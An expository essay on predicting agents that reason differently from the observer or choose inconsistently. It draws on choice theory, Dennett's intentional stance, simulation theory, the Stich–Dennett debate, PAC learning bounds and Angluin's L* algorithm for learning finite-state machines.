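# Predicting agents that reason differently from the observer, and predicting inconsistent agents

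## What does it mean to predict an agent, and what makes one unfamiliar or inconsistent?

To predict an agent is to work out in advance what it will do. The agent may be a person, an animal or a computer program, and so may the observer making the prediction. People do this all day without much noticing. Drivers expect oncoming cars to keep to their lane, and bakers make about as many loaves as they expect to sell. There are broadly three ways to predict an agent. The observer can imagine itself in the agent's place and ask what it would do there. It can assume that the agent is rational and work out what a rational agent would do. Or it can record what the agent does and learn rules from the record.

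An agent tends to be harder to predict when it reasons differently from the observer, and also when its choices are inconsistent with one another. People often conflate these two difficulties with each other and with randomness and complexity, and call all four "unpredictability". Distinguishing them requires a few definitions.

An agent's decision process is the series of internal steps that leads from its situation to an action. Its policy is the mapping from situations to actions, or to probabilities of actions, regardless of the process. A child counting on her fingers and a pocket calculator have different processes but the same policy for small sums. To predict an agent, an observer needs to know only its policy. One way to work out the policy is to know the process, which is easiest when the observer shares it. An unfamiliar agent has a different process from the observer's, so the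 observer cannot predict it by imagining itself in the agent's place.

### When choices fit one ranking

Economists have the most exact account of consistency. A menu is the set of options from which an agent chooses on one occasion, and a choice function is a rule that assigns to every possible menu the option the agent chooses from it. The agent is consistent if one fixed ranking of the options accounts for all of these choices, meaning that it always chooses the highest-ranked option on the menu. Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler (2002), in *Rationalizing Choice Functions by Multiple Rationales*, give a test for this called independence of irrelevant alternatives, under which removing unchosen options from a menu must not change the agent's choice. A single ranking accounts for the agent's choices if and only if they pass this test.

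A related condition is transitivity, the most discussed logical property of preferences according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences*. It requires an agent that prefers A to B and B to C to prefer A to C as well. An agent that instead takes A over B, B over C, and C over A will fail the removal test whichever option it takes when all three are available. If it takes A, removing B makes it switch to C. If it takes B, removing C makes it switch to A. If it takes C, removing A makes it switch to B.

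An agent can also fail the test without any cycle. Kalai and colleagues retell an example from the game theorists Luce and Raiffa, in which a diner orders chicken when the menu has only steak and chicken, but orders steak when it also has frog's legs. The diner seems to contradict himself until one learns that he takes frog's legs as a sign of a good kitchen. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has a similar case of a polite guest who declines the last apple in the bowl, but would take it if there were an orange beside it. Her choices fit a single ranking if the lone apple is described as "the last piece of fruit". Sen (1993) concludes in *Internal Consistency of Choice* that nobody can tell whether a choice function is consistent without looking at something outside the choices, such as the agent's aims, values or norms.

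Sen's point is right, but an observer can take it too far. With enough redescription, every menu gets its own reasons, as Kalai and colleagues point out. No agent then counts as inconsistent, and the term doesn't help predict anything. A workable rule is to fix a description of the options before the agent chooses, using features the observer can see, and to judge consistency relative to that description.

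The removal test assumes a complete set of menus, which observers rarely have. When some menus are missing, an observer needs a stronger condition to infer a transitive ranking, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Preferences*. This condition rules out chains of choices, of any length, that lead back to where they began.

None of this depends on what goes on inside the agent. Kalai and colleagues describe someone who picks the most moral option if it is moral enough, and otherwise picks the one that suits him best. He switches between two motives, yet his choices fit a single ranking: the sufficiently moral options come first, in order of morality, and the rest follow in order of self-interest. If he instead uses a similar-sounding process, giving up on morality when the moral option would hurt his own interests too much, there may be no such ranking.

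### Four agents and three hotels

Four travellers choose among three hotels. Hotel A has four stars and costs 150 a night, B has three stars and costs 90, and C has two stars, costs 100 and is on the beach.

The reverser wants as few stars as possible. The cycler first rules out any hotel that another on the menu beats on both stars and price, then picks a beach hotel if any remain, and otherwise the hotel with the most stars. (This rule adapts one from Rubinstein and Salant (2008), *Some Thoughts on the Principle of Revealed Preference*.) The coin-flipper tosses a coin to choose between two hotels and rolls a die to choose among three. The calendar traveller has a list that ranks the three hotels for each day of the year, with no pattern to the rankings, and follows the ranking for the current day.

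| Traveller | A or B | B or C | A or C | A, B or C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverser | B | C | C | C |
| Cycler | A | B | C | A |
| Coin-flipper | even odds | even odds | even odds | one in three each |
| Calendar traveller | by date | by date | by date | by date |

An observer who likes stars and imagines itself in the reverser's place wrongly predicts the reverser's choice from all four menus. But the reverser is consistent. Rubinstein and Salant make the same point with a man who acts to minimise his own happiness. His choices fit a ranking, but it runs opposite to what he would enjoy. Consistency also makes the reverser's choices quick to learn. If it chooses C from the full menu, the observer can infer that it will choose C from both pairs that contain C, and then only needs to see its choice between A and B.

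An observer who assumes that the cycler ranks its options will see it choose A over B and B over C, and wrongly expect it to choose A over C. Someone who knows the cycler's rule always predicts correctly. Someone who knows only the kind of rule (strike out, then choose) can work out the other choices from two observations. Suppose the cycler chooses C from A and C, but A from A, B and C. Adding B stopped it from choosing C even though it did not choose B, so B must eliminate C whenever both are available. The cycler will therefore choose B over C. Its choice from all three options was then really between A and B, so it will also choose A over B.

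If an agent chooses between two options by flipping a fair coin, an observer will predict its individual choices correctly half the time, however long the observer watches. But the observer can predict the totals fairly well. In 1,000 choices between A and B, the agent will pick A between about 470 and 530 times with 95% probability.

An observer with a copy of the calendar traveller's list can predict every booking. Without the list, an observer who never considers the date cannot distinguish this traveller from the coin-flipper. One who does consider it must still learn each of the 365 entries separately, because knowing the booking for 3 March doesn't help predict the one for 4 March.

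Unfamiliarity, inconsistency, randomness and complexity are therefore distinct properties. Unfamiliarity is a relation between two parties, so a second cycler could predict the first by asking what it would do itself. Inconsistency is a property of the pattern of choices, under a given description of the options. Choices are random if they vary when the situation looks the same to the observer, so randomness depends partly on what the observer can see. Complexity is the length of the policy when written down. The coin-flipper's policy takes one sentence, while a traveller with a fixed but patternless ranking of ten thousand hotels is entirely consistent but has a very long policy.

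The standard argument against cyclic preferences relies on an inconsistent agent being easy to predict. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's version, a stamp collector prefers stamp A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay ten cents for any exchange she prefers. She trades A for C with a dealer, then C for B, then B for A. She now has her original stamp and thirty cents less. The dealer can make and repeat these trades only because he knows which exchange she will accept next.

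### Dennett's three stances

In *Intentional Systems*, the philosopher Dennett (1971) considered how someone playing chess against a computer, a machine that works nothing like a person, might predict its next move. He distinguished three strategies, which he called stances.

From the physical stance, the player predicts the machine's reply from the actual state of its hardware and the laws of nature, by following the energy through the circuits. Dennett thought this would work in principle but be hopelessly laborious in practice. The physical stance is used for breakdowns, because it is the only stance that lets an observer predict a malfunction. Often this takes very little physics, as when the machine has no power because it isn't plugged in.

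A player who takes the design stance toward a chess computer ignores the hardware and relies on what each part is for. Given the program, the player can carry out its instructions by hand and arrive at the same move, provided the machine works as designed. Most people predict an alarm clock this way. But the best chess programs of 1971 were already too complicated for even their designers to predict by this method.

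That leaves the intentional stance. The player assumes that the machine works as designed and that its design is good, then asks which move would be most rational given the machine's goals (checkmate, winning pieces), the rules, and its information about the position. Dennett holds that the prediction is the same whether or not one calls the information "beliefs" and the goals "desires".

An observer taking the intentional stance can predict a chess computer's move without knowing how it computes, by assuming that it is well designed and working out the best move. If only one move avoids mate, any good enough process will find it, whether that process is a search through thousands of positions or a grandmaster's intuition. Dennett bets that if a thousand American mathematicians were asked for seven times five, more than nine hundred would answer thirty-five. One could make the same bet about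 Martians, if one could talk to them. But winning the bet wouldn't show how mathematicians or Martians multiply.

This makes the stance attractive for predicting unfamiliar agents. Dennett imagines a planet of creatures that may differ from humans in any way. If natural selection shaped them, an observer can work out what they need and what endangers them, attribute suitable beliefs and desires to them, and predict their behavior from these. He claims that the observer carries over only the notions of rationality, perception and action from the human case, though critics have disputed this.

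Dennett acknowledges that the method can fail in several ways. The observer may not know the agent's goals or information, or these may not single out one best action. The observer may also be worse than the agent at finding the best action. Finally, the agent may have flaws that the observer cannot discover by assuming it is well designed. In that last case, he says, the observer keeps adding exceptions to the theory until prediction becomes too cumbersome, and ends up back at the design stance. In the hotel example, the observer can predict the reverser by replacing one goal with another. But no ranking of the hotels fits the cycler, so the observer does better to learn its two-step rule, that is, its design.

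### Actions, outcomes and probabilities

Dennett's case of the outclassed observer is now normal in chess, since no human can reliably predict a modern engine's moves. Yet anyone can predict who will win. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Belief in Intelligence* gives the example of Garry Kasparov, the former world champion, playing a lesser grandmaster. Yudkowsky cannot predict either man's moves, and his best guess in a given position would be the same for both. His belief that Kasparov is the better player is a belief that the final position will be a win for Kasparov. Similarly, a visitor whose friend drives her to the airport through an unfamiliar city may be unable to predict a single turn but quite sure that they will arrive at the airport.

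An observer may therefore be able to predict an agent's action but not the outcome, or the reverse. Predicting the outcome doesn't require the agent to be clever. A reader replied to Yudkowsky that one can predict the temperature of a room with a thermostat months ahead without knowing when the heating will come on. But the agent must be able to reach its goal, and the observer must be right about what that goal is. If Kasparov had agreed to lose, confidence that he would win would have been misplaced.

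An observer who can't predict an agent's exact action may still be able to predict more than the outcome. Dennett (1981) notes in *True Believers* that a typical chess position has very many legal moves, but perhaps half a dozen with anything to be said for them. Narrowing the field that far is already useful. Probabilities are the natural way to express this partial knowledge. For weak and strong players alike, the chess model in *Scoping the Mind With Turing's Chess Machine* gives each move a probability that depends on how good the move is compared with the alternatives and on the player's Elo rating, the standard measure of playing strength.

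Such forecasts can't be judged simply as right or wrong. An observer is calibrated if the things to which it gives a 70 per cent chance happen about 70 per cent of the time. But an observer can be calibrated without being able to predict individual choices. If the calendar traveller's list includes each of the three hotels equally often, an observer who gives each a one-in-three chance every day will be calibrated over the year, even though a copy of the list would let it predict every choice. The Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, also rewards confidence when it is justified. For each option, it takes the difference between the forecast probability and what happened (1 if the agent chose the option, 0 if not), squares it and adds up the squares, so lower scores are better. When all three hotels are available, the one-in-three forecast scores 2/3 every day, and the observer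 with the list scores 0. When a coin-flipper chooses between two options, A and B, even odds score 0.5 each time, while forecasting A with certainty scores 0 or 2 and averages 1. No forecast has a better expected score than the true probabilities, so even odds are the best forecast for a coin-flipper.

These distinctions leave three questions. How can an observer predict an agent that reasons differently, when it can no longer safely rely on imagining itself in the agent's place? How much harder does inconsistency make prediction, given that the cycler was no harder to learn than the reverser for someone who knew what kind of rule to look for? How much of what people have learnt from predicting one another, animals and simpler machines applies to AI systems?

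## How far can an observer use its own mind as the model?

Someone can guess what a friend who has just missed the last train home will do next by imagining himself in the friend's place and noticing what he would decide. In 1986 the philosophers Robert Gordon and Jane Heal separately proposed that people often predict one another this way. Alvin Goldman took up the idea a few years later, and it became known as simulation theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation* traces it back to David Hume and Adam Smith on sympathy.

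Gordon and Heal argued against what philosophers call the theory-theory, the view that people use a theory to predict one another. On this view, everyone acquires many general rules about minds, mostly without being able to state them. One such rule might be that people tend to do what they think will get them what they want.

### Running one's own decisions on someone else's inputs

In *Minimal Rationality*, Cherniak (1981) retells a Sherlock Holmes story that can illustrate the steps of a simulation. Holmes's opponent has hidden a photograph in a room. While she is next door, Holmes gets Watson to throw a smoke bomb into the room and shout "fire", then watches her run to the hiding place.

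If Holmes planned this by simulation, he began with the situation as she would see it: smoke, a shout, and a photograph she badly wants to keep. He pretended to believe and want what she did, and set aside his own knowledge that nothing was burning. He then ran his own decision process on these pretended beliefs and desires "off-line", meaning disconnected from action, so that it produced a prediction. Finally, he attributed the decision to her. He needed no general knowledge of what makes people tick, because he used his own decision process to do "the ticking for them", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts it.

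Holmes could have given his simulation the wrong inputs. Perhaps Irene Adler would rather see the photograph burn than let him have it. Or he might have used his own knowledge that the smoke bomb was harmless and predicted that she would ignore it. He could repair either mistake by correcting the pretended desire or belief and running the simulation again.

A difference in process is harder to correct for. The observer can simulate the reverser from the hotel example by pretending to dislike stars, but no pretended ranking will produce the cycler's choices. Once he has seen what the cycler picks, he could pretend to have a different preference for each pair of hotels, but then he is predicting from the record of those picks, and the pretending adds nothing.

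The observer's process can differ in detail from the other agent's, but it has to give the same answer in the case at hand, even when that answer is wrong. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, arrowheads at the ends of two equal lines make one look longer. Dennett imagines training a man to press the button under the longer of two pictures and then showing him the illusion. The man will press the button under the line that looks longer. An observer who looks at the figure and asks which button he himself would press predicts this correctly without knowing anything about illusions, because the figure fools him too. An observer working from a theory would need a rule about how arrowheads affect the apparent length of a line.

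Dennett doubted that simulation could work without theory. His challenge, discussed in the encyclopedia article *Simulation Theory*, was to imagine being a suspension bridge and predict what you will do when the wind blows. Your answer depends on how much engineering you know, and Dennett asked why pretending to be another person should be any different. Goldman replied that people have nothing in them that works like a bridge, but they do have a decision process much like other people's. Given the same beliefs and desires, that process should reach the same decision, whether or not its owner can describe how it works.

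This is a good answer for agents that reason much like the observer. It also implies that simulation turns into theorising as the other agent's process becomes less like the observer's. The observer can easily miss this change because it still feels like imagining.

### An overpriced lottery ticket

The two accounts imply different mistakes in prediction. If people predict others by running their own decision process, any quirk in that process should show up in their predictions. If they use a theory, they should miss any quirk the theory leaves out.

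In an experiment the psychologist Ellen Langer published in 1975, office workers paid a dollar for a lottery ticket that they either chose or were handed. When later asked their selling price, those who chose wanted $8.67 on average and the others $1.96, although every ticket had the same chance of winning. Stephen Stich and Shaun Nichols, two philosophers critical of simulation theory, argued that people who only hear about the experiment fail to predict this gap. If those people would have shown the same quirk themselves, they can't have made their predictions by running the mental process that produces it.

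A defender of simulation can reply that hearing about a ticket is different from holding one, so the listeners may have run the right process on the wrong inputs. Anton Kühberger, Josef Perner and colleagues later had trouble reproducing Langer's gap, and if the gap isn't real, the listeners were right not to predict it. The experiment doesn't settle which account is right, and many philosophers now think people use both methods. It still gives an observer reason to be careful, because imagining a situation may leave out the feature that moves the person in it.

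### Charity and humanity

Both accounts assume that the other agent has beliefs and desires for the observer to work out. Some philosophers have argued that an observer can work these out only if the agent is largely rational, or largely like the observer.

Donald Davidson's version is the principle of charity, which he developed from the work of W. V. Quine. Suppose a stranger who speaks an unknown language points at a black cloud and utters a sentence. He may be saying that it will rain, or he may be saying, wrongly, that it will stay dry. An interpreter can't tell which from his words alone, because she knows neither what they mean nor what he believes. To get started, she has to assume that he is mostly right and mostly consistent.

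Cherniak quotes Davidson's claim in *Psychology as Philosophy* that anyone who attributes beliefs is committed to finding "a large degree of rationality and consistency" in the agent. Davidson applied this to preferences too, doubting that anyone could say what should convince us that a man preferred a to b, b to c, and c to a at the same time. The cycler's choices follow this pattern, so an observer who agrees with Davidson can record them but can't say what the cycler prefers.

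In *Reference, Meaning, and Belief* (1973), Richard Grandy proposed a principle of humanity instead of the principle of charity. Under his principle, the interpreter should assume that the other person's beliefs, desires and surroundings are connected in ways as similar to her own as possible, even if that means concluding that he is mistaken.

In Grandy's example, Paul arrives at a party and says that the man with a martini is a philosopher. Paul can see a man drinking water from a martini glass, but that man is not a philosopher. The only man who really has a martini is a philosopher, but he is out of sight. Under the principle of charity, we interpret Paul as talking about the man he has never seen, because that makes his remark true. Under the principle of humanity, we interpret him as making a mistake about the man he can see, as anyone in his position would. Grandy thought that we predict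 other people by using ourselves as the model, so an interpretation is of little use for prediction if it connects their thoughts in ways that ours would never connect.

The principle of charity helps predict an agent that reasons better than the observer, as long as the observer can work out what good reasoning would recommend. The principle of humanity helps when the agent makes the same mistakes as the observer. Neither helps much with an agent that is irrational in an unfamiliar way.

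Dennett drew the stronger conclusion that when a person sincerely contradicts himself, there is no coherent description of him in terms of beliefs. His example is a mouse that sees a cat at the hole on its left and cheese at another. Everyone expects it to go for the cheese. That prediction assumes that the mouse combines its belief that there is a cat on the left with its belief that if there is a cat on the left, it had better not go left. Without this assumption, the mouse might do something "utterly stupid", and knowing its beliefs would not help predict what it does.

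Taken to its limit, this means that nobody can assign beliefs and goals to a sufficiently inconsistent agent. Fodor and Lepore, in *Is Intentional Ascription Intrinsically Normative?*, quote Dennett's summary of a view he saw emerging among philosophers, that beliefs do not, strictly speaking, exist, though talk of them is "practically indispensable". On such a view, when talk of beliefs stops working for an agent, the agent has no hidden beliefs that the observer has failed to find.

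### Stich's objection

In *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (first published in 1981), Stich (2011) replies that people describe irrational agents in terms of beliefs all the time. In one example, a boy at a lemonade stand gives a customer two cents too little change. According to Dennett, the customer should first suspect the boy's information or his aims. Perhaps he thinks a quarter is worth 23 cents, or perhaps he is cheating. Stich says the customer will first think that the boy isn't very good at sums yet.

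His other cases are just as ordinary. An astronaut sends his craft into a spin because he made a mistake in a hand calculation or forgot to allow for an asteroid he could see through the window. Smith knows that one taste of chocolate will give him a week of painful hives, but he buys the bar at the checkout. An ideally rational agent believes everything that follows from its beliefs and wants only what it ought to want, so it could not do any of these things. An observer who assumes ideal rationality will therefore predict that the change is correct, the spacecraft stays steady and Smith doesn't buy the chocolate.

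Stich also mentions the reasoning problems of the psychologists Peter Wason and Philip Johnson-Laird. In *Could Man Be an Irrational Animal?*, he remarks that much of what such experiments found would have appalled Aristotle. In the best-known problem, four cards show E, K, 4 and 7. Each has a letter on one side and a number on the other, and the subject must say which cards to turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel has an even number on its back. The answer is E and 7, because only an odd number behind the E or a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule. Most people choose E and 4, or just E, and in the early experiments fewer than one in ten got it right.

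An observer who assumes rationality predicts E and 7, and is nearly always wrong. An observer who simulates and has never seen the puzzle will probably choose E and 4 and expect others to do the same, so he will often be right. A logician who simulates will do as badly as the observer who assumes rationality, unless she can ignore what she knows about logic. Someone who has read the results can predict E and 4 without simulating.

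Stich argues that people measure one another against themselves rather than against ideal rationality. He compares two employees. Oscar, a safety engineer, failed to halt an operation that ended in an explosion. His data logically implied a warning sign, but nobody proved the theorem needed to show this until six months after the accident. Otto had memorised an instruction to order an evacuation if a red light flashed. He was paying attention and saw the light, but it never occurred to him to order the evacuation.

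Both men failed to draw a conclusion that followed from what they believed. Everyone understands Oscar, but nobody would accept Otto's story, and investigators would look for a hidden motive. Stich explains that we can imagine failing as Oscar did but not as Otto did. For the same reason, he thinks, we can't explain the exotic and the insane in terms of beliefs. They are too unlike us, however closely they match an ideal of rationality. This view is close to Grandy's principle of humanity, and it attributes the difficulty to unfamiliarity rather than inconsistency.

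Stich also attacks the evolutionary argument that Dennett used to support the assumption of rationality. Natural selection favours useful beliefs, which need not be true. An animal that falls ill once and then avoids every food that looks similar will hold many false beliefs about what is poisonous, but may live longer as a result. Even methods that usually give true beliefs where the animal evolved may be logically invalid, and give wrong answers when the animal applies them too broadly. An observer who knows only that an agent evolved can't safely predict that it will reason well.

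### Dennett's reply

Stich thought Dennett could respond in two ways. He could keep the ideal and play down the cases that don't fit it, or he could describe a range of imperfect agents, each with stated limits on memory and reasoning, and find out by observation which one fits a given person. In 1971 Dennett had been reluctant about the second option. He compared it to adding a rule to chess under which a game with up to k illegal moves still counts as legal. Bad players may well make three illegal moves a game without anyone noticing, but that doesn't mean they are playing by different rules.

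Stich quotes Dennett conceding that people don't predict their neighbours "like mad Leibnizians" from pure principles of reason, and that they learn generalisations about what others believe and want. Dennett still insisted that these generalisations rest on an underlying assumption of rationality.

Dennett's direct answer, *Making Sense of Ourselves* (1981), returns to the lemonade stand and asks exactly what the boy believes as he hands over the coins. However many beliefs one adds to the story, none of them justifies a slip in subtraction. To explain the slip, Dennett argued, one has to stop appealing to beliefs and desires and look at how the boy does his sums.

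Stich is right that the customer has no difficulty understanding the boy and keeps treating him as someone with beliefs. But Dennett has a point about what she can predict. She knows the boy is bad at sums, so she has reason to count her change, but to predict how much she will be short she would need to know how he subtracts and where in the sum he tends to make mistakes.

Sometimes a rough generalisation is enough to predict a lapse. Dennett's example is a spectator at a chess game who says that a player will forget all about a knight once his opponent has moved the queen. The spectator predicts this lapse in terms of what the player will have in mind. Dennett thought that such a hunch, if ever given rigorous support, would become a prediction from the player's design, but the opponent can use it with or without that support.

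### Minimal rationality

Cherniak thinks both sides have overlooked the positions between them. If an observer requires no rationality of an agent and counts it as believing whatever it would say yes to, the agent might believe that it is below a dam, that the dam breaks if it rains, and that it is raining, yet never conclude that it should leave. The observer could not use these beliefs to predict what the agent will do.

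Now suppose the observer requires agents to be ideally rational, meaning that they make every inference worth making given their beliefs and desires. Many mathematicians would love to know whether Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above two is the sum of two primes, follows from the axioms of arithmetic. An ideal agent in their position would have worked it out, but nobody concludes from their failure to do so that they don't believe the axioms. Every real agent has limited memory and time, so none meets the ideal, and an observer who insists on it can't use beliefs to predict anyone.

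Since people do predict one another from their beliefs, Cherniak concludes that the standard must lie in between. An agent with given beliefs and desires must attempt some, but not necessarily all, of the actions that would, according to its beliefs, tend to satisfy its desires. It must also make some of the useful inferences and remove some of the inconsistencies in its beliefs. He adds that it must not attempt too many inappropriate actions, because otherwise an agent that acted at random would eventually act appropriately often enough to count as having any beliefs whatsoever.

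Cherniak acknowledges that an observer can predict very little from "some but not all" alone. To predict which inferences an agent will make, the observer needs to know which ones the agent finds easy and what the agent has in mind at the time. A man who is thinking both that playing the trumpet angers his landlord and that he is now playing it will almost certainly conclude that he is angering his landlord, but he may well not if he has never put the two thoughts together.

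This is also Cherniak's answer to Dennett's comparison with chess. The agent's psychology fixes how much error to tolerate, so the level isn't arbitrary. The answer works, but most of the prediction then relies on psychology rather than rationality. A human observer already shares much of other people's psychology, and can often find out how hard an inference is for them by trying it. With an unfamiliar agent, the observer would have to learn from scratch which inferences it finds easy.

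### Predicting without beliefs

Even if Dennett's strong conclusion is right, it limits only what an observer can say about an agent's beliefs and goals. The observer may still be able to predict the agent. Dennett gives the example of a psychiatric patient who is obsessively countersuggestive, meaning that he does the opposite of whatever anyone suggests. An attendant who has noticed this can easily steer him without having any idea what he believes. Dennett counts this as a kind of design stance.

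People switch between methods like this in everyday life. In the Less Wrong forum post *To what degree do you model people as agents?*, the writer says she predicts her brother best by imagining that she has his goals and abilities. She predicts certain other people better by ignoring what they say they want and going by what they have done before. Her roommate says she'll do the dishes and then doesn't, and the writer gets angry each time because she keeps relying on the promise. This is only one person's impression, but the roommate's record is a better guide than her promises.

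An observer who gives up on beliefs and goals, however, loses some of the ability to predict what an agent will do when circumstances change. Dennett describes a mouse trained to take exactly four steps forward and press a bar with its nose for food. During training, an observer who has learnt the rule "four steps, then press" makes the same predictions as one who thinks the mouse wants food and that it believes the bar will deliver it. If the experimenter then moves the bar an inch further away, the first observer must predict that the mouse will jab its nose into empty air, while the second predicts a fifth step.

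## How can an observer learn rules for an agent it cannot imagine being?

Dennett's hospital attendant could steer a countersuggestive patient after learning one rule about him. An observer can try to learn such rules for any agent whose behaviour it can record. It first chooses a hypothesis class, the set of policies it treats as possible before seeing any data. Then it watches the agent, discards every policy that mispredicts a case, and tests one of the remaining policies on cases it has not used yet.

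Suppose a program plays two slot machines. It stays at one machine until it has lost twice in a row, then switches to the other and starts counting losses again. No fixed ranking of the machines fits its choices, and the observer may have no idea why anything would play like this, but the rule is short. The observer wants to predict, after any sequence of wins and losses, whether the program will switch before its next play.

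Choosing the class takes the most judgement. *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (Albrecht and Stone, 2018) surveys the methods that computer scientists use and lists their assumptions. Some assume that the agent always does the same thing after the same history, some that its behaviour never changes, and many that the observer knows which parts of the history matter. When the observer doesn't know this and can't reconstruct it from the record, the predictions can be very unreliable. For example, an observer can't learn the calendar traveller's rule from a record that leaves out the dates.

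### How many observations are enough?

The observer might guess that the slot-machine program has three internal states. An internal state is whatever the agent carries over from the past that affects what it does next. Each state has a label (switch or stay) and two arrows to the next state, one for a win and one for a loss. There are 2³ ways to choose the labels and 3⁶ ways to draw the arrows, so the class contains 5,832 machines.

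A standard result in learning theory gives a number of observations that is enough for any finite class:

m ≥ (1/ε)(ln|H| + ln(1/δ))

Here H is the hypothesis class, |H| is the number of policies in it, ln is the natural logarithm, and m is the number of observed cases. The observer chooses ε, the fraction of future cases it can tolerate getting wrong, and δ, the risk it accepts of ending up with a policy worse than that. If m is at least this large, then with probability at least 1 − δ, every policy that fits all m cases will be wrong on at most a fraction ε of future cases.

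The proof starts with a policy that is wrong on more than a fraction ε of cases. The chance that it gets one random case right is less than 1 − ε, so the chance that it gets m independent cases all right is less than (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is at most e^(−εm). There are at most |H| such policies, so the chance that at least one of them gets all m cases right is at most |H|e^(−εm). Requiring this to be no more than δ and solving for m gives the bound.

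In each case, the observer restarts the program, gives it a random sequence of wins and losses, and notes whether it switches at the end. If the observer accepts a 1 per cent risk that its error rate will exceed 5 per cent, 266 cases are enough for the 5,832 machines. If it instead considered every rule that depends on the last ten outcomes, the bound would rise to 14,288 cases, because there are 1,024 possible runs of ten outcomes and two responses to each, which makes 2¹⁰²⁴ rules.

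The bound assumes that the true policy is in H, but the larger class still doesn't contain it. After ten straight losses, the program's decision to switch depends on whether the losing streak's length is even or odd, which the last ten outcomes don't reveal. If wins and losses are equally likely, the best rule in the class is wrong less than once in a thousand plays. But an observer who discards a rule at its first mistake will eventually discard every rule in the class, including the best one.

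The bound also assumes that future cases come from the same distribution as the observed ones. If the observer only watches the program at machines that pay out 95 per cent of the time, the chance that two given consecutive plays are both losses is only 1 in 400. The observations may then fail to rule out "always stay", and that rule will predict well until the program moves to machines that pay out less often.

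The observer should therefore keep some cases back for testing. A policy that is wrong more than 5 per cent of the time has less than a 1 per cent chance of getting 90 fresh random cases right. Unlike the bound, this test works even if the class does not contain the true policy, though the fresh cases must resemble the future ones.

### The trouble with only watching

The bound covers the number of observations needed but not the computing time. With ten internal states instead of three, 1,152 cases are enough, but there are about 10²³ machines to check. Checking them all at a billion machines a second would take more than three million years.

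The observer could skip the full check and look only for the smallest machine that fits its record. A large one is easy to find, because a machine with a separate state for every observed sequence fits the whole record, but that machine predicts nothing about sequences the observer hasn't seen.

Finding the smallest machine is an NP-complete problem. Anyone can quickly check whether a proposed machine fits, but nobody knows a method that finds the smallest one quickly in every case, and most computer scientists believe there is none. Albrecht and Stone credit the result to E. Mark Gold (1978) and Leonard Pitt (1989). Finding a fairly small machine is also hard in general. *The Minimum Consistent DFA Problem Cannot be Approximated Within any Polynomial* (Pitt and Warmuth, 1993) shows that, if NP-complete problems have no fast solution, no fast method can guarantee a machine whose size stays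 below the smallest size raised to a fixed power, whichever power is chosen.

One proof uses a seating problem to show that it is hard to find the smallest machine that fits a record of behaviour. A host wants to seat guests at K tables so that no two who have quarrelled share a table, which is an NP-complete problem. The proof describes an agent that receives two signals, the first naming a guest and the second naming a quarrel. For each quarrel, the record shows the agent acting if the first signal named one of the two guests involved and not acting if it named the other. Those two guests must therefore have put the agent into different states, or it would have responded to both in the same way. Guests who have not quarrelled can share a state. A machine with K + 1 states (one per table and a starting state) fits the record exactly when K tables are enough, so anyone who could always find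 the smallest machine quickly could also solve every seating problem quickly.

*Learning deterministic finite-state machines from the prefixes of a single string* (Dumitru, Yoshinaka and Shinohara, 2026) extends this kind of proof to a record of one unbroken run, which is usually all an observer has when they can't restart the agent. The proof needs only two possible signals and two possible responses. These results concern the worst case. They rule out a method that is fast for every agent with many states, but an ordinary computer can search all 5,832 three-state machines in a moment.

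### Asking instead of watching

An observer that can choose what to try on the agent can avoid this search. In 1987 the computer scientist Dana Angluin published an algorithm called L*, which uses two kinds of query. In a membership query, the observer asks what the agent does after a particular sequence. In an equivalence query, the observer proposes a whole machine and asks whether it is right. If it is wrong, the observer gets back a sequence on which it fails.

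An observer can use L* to learn the slot-machine program, with W standing for a win and X for a loss. The observer first asks whether the program switches at the start, after W and after X. The answer is no each time, so the simplest machine that fits has one state and never switches. The observer proposes this machine and learns that it is wrong for XX, because the program switches after two losses in a row.

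The observer now adds X and XX to the sequences it is studying, along with each of these followed by one more win or loss. Next it looks for sequences that it has wrongly treated as the same state. The program doesn't switch at the start or after X, so these look like the same state. But one more loss makes it switch after X and not at the start, so they must be different states. The observer therefore adds a column to its table that records what happens after one more loss.

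| Sequence so far | Switches now? | Switches after one more loss? |
|---|---|---|
| Start | No | No |
| X | No | Yes |
| XX | Yes | No |
| W | No | No |
| XW | No | No |
| XXW | No | No |
| XXX | No | Yes |

The top three rows all differ, so each stands for a state: no losses yet, one loss, and just switched. The other four rows show where the arrows go. Each matches one of the top three, so the table is "closed" and the machine needs no more states. A win always leads back to the row for the start. A loss leads from the start to X, from X to XX, and from XX to XXX, whose row matches the row for X. The observer proposes this machine, and it is correct. Finding it took eleven membership queries and two equivalence queries.

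L* is fast because the observer can look for a sequence that separates two states instead of guessing from a record whether one exists. *L\* Search and Inference of Deterministic Finite Automata* (2016) explains that the algorithm's running time grows only as a polynomial in the number of states of the smallest correct machine. The equivalence queries are a problem because someone who already knew whether the machine was right would hardly need to learn it. In practice, the observer can try random sequences and look for a mistake. As before, 90 sequences without a mistake are good evidence that the machine is right at least 95 per cent of the time.

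Random testing can miss a state that only a rare sequence reaches. If an agent behaves normally until it meets one particular series of 20 wins and losses, a random series of that length will trigger the abnormal behavior about once in a million tries. L* also assumes that the agent never acts at random and that the observer can restart it, which rules out most people and animals, so it suits devices better. Topos Institute (2022) slides show models that researchers obtained with L* from a bank card and from the part of Windows 8 that handles internet connections.

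### Working backwards from actions to goals

So far the observer has assumed nothing about what the agent wants, and it has needed dozens or hundreds of observations. It can often manage with a handful if it assumes that the agent pursues a goal in a sensible way. This is Dennett's intentional stance, and Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, turned it into a calculation:

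P(goal | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal) × P(goal)

P(goal) is how likely the observer thought each goal was before seeing the agent act. P(actions | goal) is how likely an agent with that goal would be to take the observed actions, which the observer gets from a model of planning. ∝ means "is proportional to", so the observer multiplies the two numbers for each goal and then scales the results to add up to one.

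Baker and colleagues assume that the agent usually takes efficient routes but sometimes doesn't. A number, β, sets how closely the agent sticks to efficient routes. The agent almost always takes the best route when β is high and picks at random when β is zero.

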